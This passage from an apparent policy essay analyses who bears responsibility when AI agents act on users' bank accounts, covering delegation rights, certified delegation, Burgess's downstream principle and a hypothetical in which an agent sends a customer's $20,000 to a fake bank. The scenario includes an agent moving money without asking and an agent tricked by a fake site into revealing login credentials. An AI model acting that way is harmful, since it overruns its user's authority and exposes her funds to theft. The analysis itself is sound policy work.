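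Under Chesney's reasoning, a customer can use her account but can't have a machine use it for her if the platform objects. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether a person must use an account by hand or may use it through an automated proxy. They define a *delegation right* as an account holder's authority to appoint such a proxy. Under their definition, she can withdraw the permission at any time, and the proxy acts as her representative, not as a new account holder, and can do only what she could do herself.

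Zhang and Xu compare three ways of allocating this control: the platform decides, the user decides, or the user decides provided that the agent meets certain standards. They study the effects with an economic model in which the user, the agent's provider and the platform each invest before bargaining over the gains. The model divides the gains by the *Shapley value*, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join.

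For example, suppose a shopping agent creates $90 of value if all three cooperate, but the provider must first spend $35 adapting the agent to the platform.

| | Platform decides | User decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value the user and provider can create without the platform's cooperation | $0 | $60 |
| Value if all three cooperate | $90 | $90 |
| Platform's share | $30 | $10 |
| User's share | $30 | $40 |
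| Provider's share | $30 | $40 |
| Provider's gain after spending $35 | −$5 | $5 |

If the platform can shut the agent out, the provider expects to lose $5, so it never adapts the agent, although adapting it would have made everyone together $55 better off. Economists call this a *hold-up* problem. A right to delegate solves it by giving the user and the provider a fallback if the platform refuses to cooperate.

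But under this right, a provider may have too little reason to prevent harm to others. Suppose a safety check costs the provider $3 and prevents $10 of expected harm, of which only $2 would fall on the provider. The provider will skip the check and leave the platform and other people with most of the harm. Zhang and Xu therefore favour *certified delegation*, which gives an agent protected access if it meets requirements such as explicit authorisation, records that others can audit, limits on how fast it sends requests, and measures to reduce risk. The platform may not refuse a certified agent merely because it is a machine, but it may refuse one that doesn't comply.

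Zhang and Xu use simulations to illustrate their model, not to estimate what would happen at any real company. They expect platform control to be better where privacy, identity or harm to third parties matters most, and user control where most of the value comes from the user and the agent. A bank account has features of both cases. An agent that moves savings can create a lot of value for the customer, as the gap between 0.1% and 4% suggests, but one bad transfer can wipe it out.

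Certification would also make it harder for a bank to use safety as a pretext for keeping deposits. If Citi had to name the requirement an agent had failed, it could still block a careless agent but not a careful one that found customers better rates. But banks that helped write the requirements could make them too strict for anyone else's agent to pass.

### The downstream principle

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, starts from his Promise Theory, which he first developed to describe software that manages computers. In this theory, an independent agent can promise only its own behaviour. Someone who throws a ball to another person, for example, can't promise a catch, because the catcher decides whether to take it.

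From this Burgess derives the *downstream principle* that whoever receives something is responsible for accepting and using it. An AI agent passes a request to a language model, which may accept or refuse it. The model returns a recommendation, which the agent's software may or may not act on. If the software acts, it may call on an outside service such as a bank, which is responsible for allowing the access. The agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the end user has final responsibility for using the whole chain.

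The principle is useful to investigators because they can go through the chain and ask at each step who could have said no. It also makes it harder for a company to blame the model it bought. If a travel company's assistant offers a room that doesn't exist, the company can't simply blame the firm that made the model, because the travel company chose to pass the answer on.

But as a way to assign blame, the principle relies too heavily on the power to refuse. A customer could have declined to use an agent, just as Jane could have declined a defibrillator, but being able to decline doesn't mean knowing of a reason to. The person farthest downstream often knows least about how the rest of the chain works, and Burgess acknowledges that users agree to terms with little thought and then forget them. He still thinks that such terms transfer responsibility for safe use to the user, except in the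 case of serious bugs, which is close to Citi's view.

Burgess softens the result by allowing evidence of negligence to change how blame is divided. He also suggests that society might one day treat an advanced agent first as an artifact, then as a minor and eventually as a responsible individual. But a minor usually has parents who can be traced, which may not be true of an agent, and an agent responsible for itself would still need money to compensate the people it harms.

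### A better savings rate

Suppose Ruth keeps $20,000 in a Citi checking account that pays 0.1%. She gives her login to an AI agent from another company and tells it to "find a better savings rate". Citi's systems let the agent in without recognising it. The agent finds what looks like an online bank paying 4.5%, opens an account in Ruth's name and transfers all her money. The bank is fake, and the money disappears.

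Ruth's instruction was vague, since "find" could mean either report back or act. She gains nothing from the vagueness because the savings are her own, whereas people in the die-roll experiments could profit from a vague instruction at someone else's expense.

The result depends on details that Ruth might not even know. The table shows how four versions of the story come out.

| What happened | Citi's terms | Regulation E, probably | Millar's two questions |
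| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth knowingly allowed the agent to move money without asking | Ruth pays | Ruth pays | Ruth answers for the permission; the provider for how well the agent checks new banks |
| Ruth wanted a comparison, but the provider's default setting let the agent move money | Ruth pays | Ruth pays | The provider answers for making Ruth's decision |
| The fake bank tricked the agent into revealing the login, and thieves made the transfer | Ruth pays | Citi pays all but $50 if Ruth reports it promptly | The thieves answer for the theft; the provider for an agent that gave away the login |
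| Ruth had already told Citi that the agent no longer had her permission | The AI section has no rule for this | Citi pays most of it | The provider answers if its agent ignored her withdrawal |

Citi's terms put the loss on Ruth in the first three versions, even though the first is the only one in which she decided to let software move her savings. Regulation E does better, but its protection depends on who made the transfer. The same fake website fools the same agent in the second and third versions, but Ruth loses $20,000 in one and $50 in the other, a difference that is close to arbitrary from her point of view.

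Unlike the terms and the regulation, Millar's questions distinguish the first version from the second. The agent should have acted for Ruth in both versions. But in the second, it moved the money because the provider had decided that agents should act without asking, and that decision was Ruth's to make. As with the defibrillator that arrives switched on, the provider would have wronged her even if the bank had been genuine and she had earned her 4.5%. The questions don't determine how much of the $20,000 the provider owes her. She could sue it for negligence, but she would have to prove what a careful provider would have done.

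Zhang and Xu's three arrangements would change what happened before the loss. If Citi controlled access and enforced its ban, Ruth would still have her $20,000 and the $20 a year it earns. If she had an unconditional right to delegate, the agent would get in and she would still lose the money. Limiting the agent to what she could do herself would not protect her, because she could have sent all her savings to a stranger. Under certified delegation, an agent that moved money without explicit authorisation would fail the standard, and Citi could block it. If Citi let an uncertified agent through, Ruth would have a good reason to ask Citi to share the loss.

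Under Burgess's principle, the provider answers for acting on the model's recommendation, and Ruth has final responsibility for using the agent at all. But Citi is also downstream, because it accepted a request to send $20,000 to an unfamiliar account, a step its terms omit.

A check at this point is worth having, even if the agent is usually right. A genuine account at 4.5% would earn Ruth $900 in a year, $880 more than she earns now. Suppose a hundred customers like her use the agent, and it picks a genuine bank for 95 of them. Together those 95 gain $83,600 in the first year, while the other five lose a total of $100,000. An agent that chooses correctly 95% of the time would therefore leave its users worse off on average, even though nearly all of them would be pleased with it.

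A simple precaution would be to require Ruth's approval before the first payment to any new recipient. Bank of America wants this, and PYMNTS reports that consumers also want an agent to ask before it completes a purchase. Her approval step would prevent the loss in the second version if she recognised the fake bank. But a website good enough to fool the agent might fool her too. She would then have been warned without having the information to judge the payment, and her approval would make it easier for both companies to blame her.

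The provider and Citi can see more than she can. Agents that run on the same model may well choose the same fake bank, so the provider could notice that dozens of its users were suddenly sending their savings to an unknown bank. Citi could notice the same pattern among its customers and hold the payments for a day while somebody checked whether the receiving bank had a licence.
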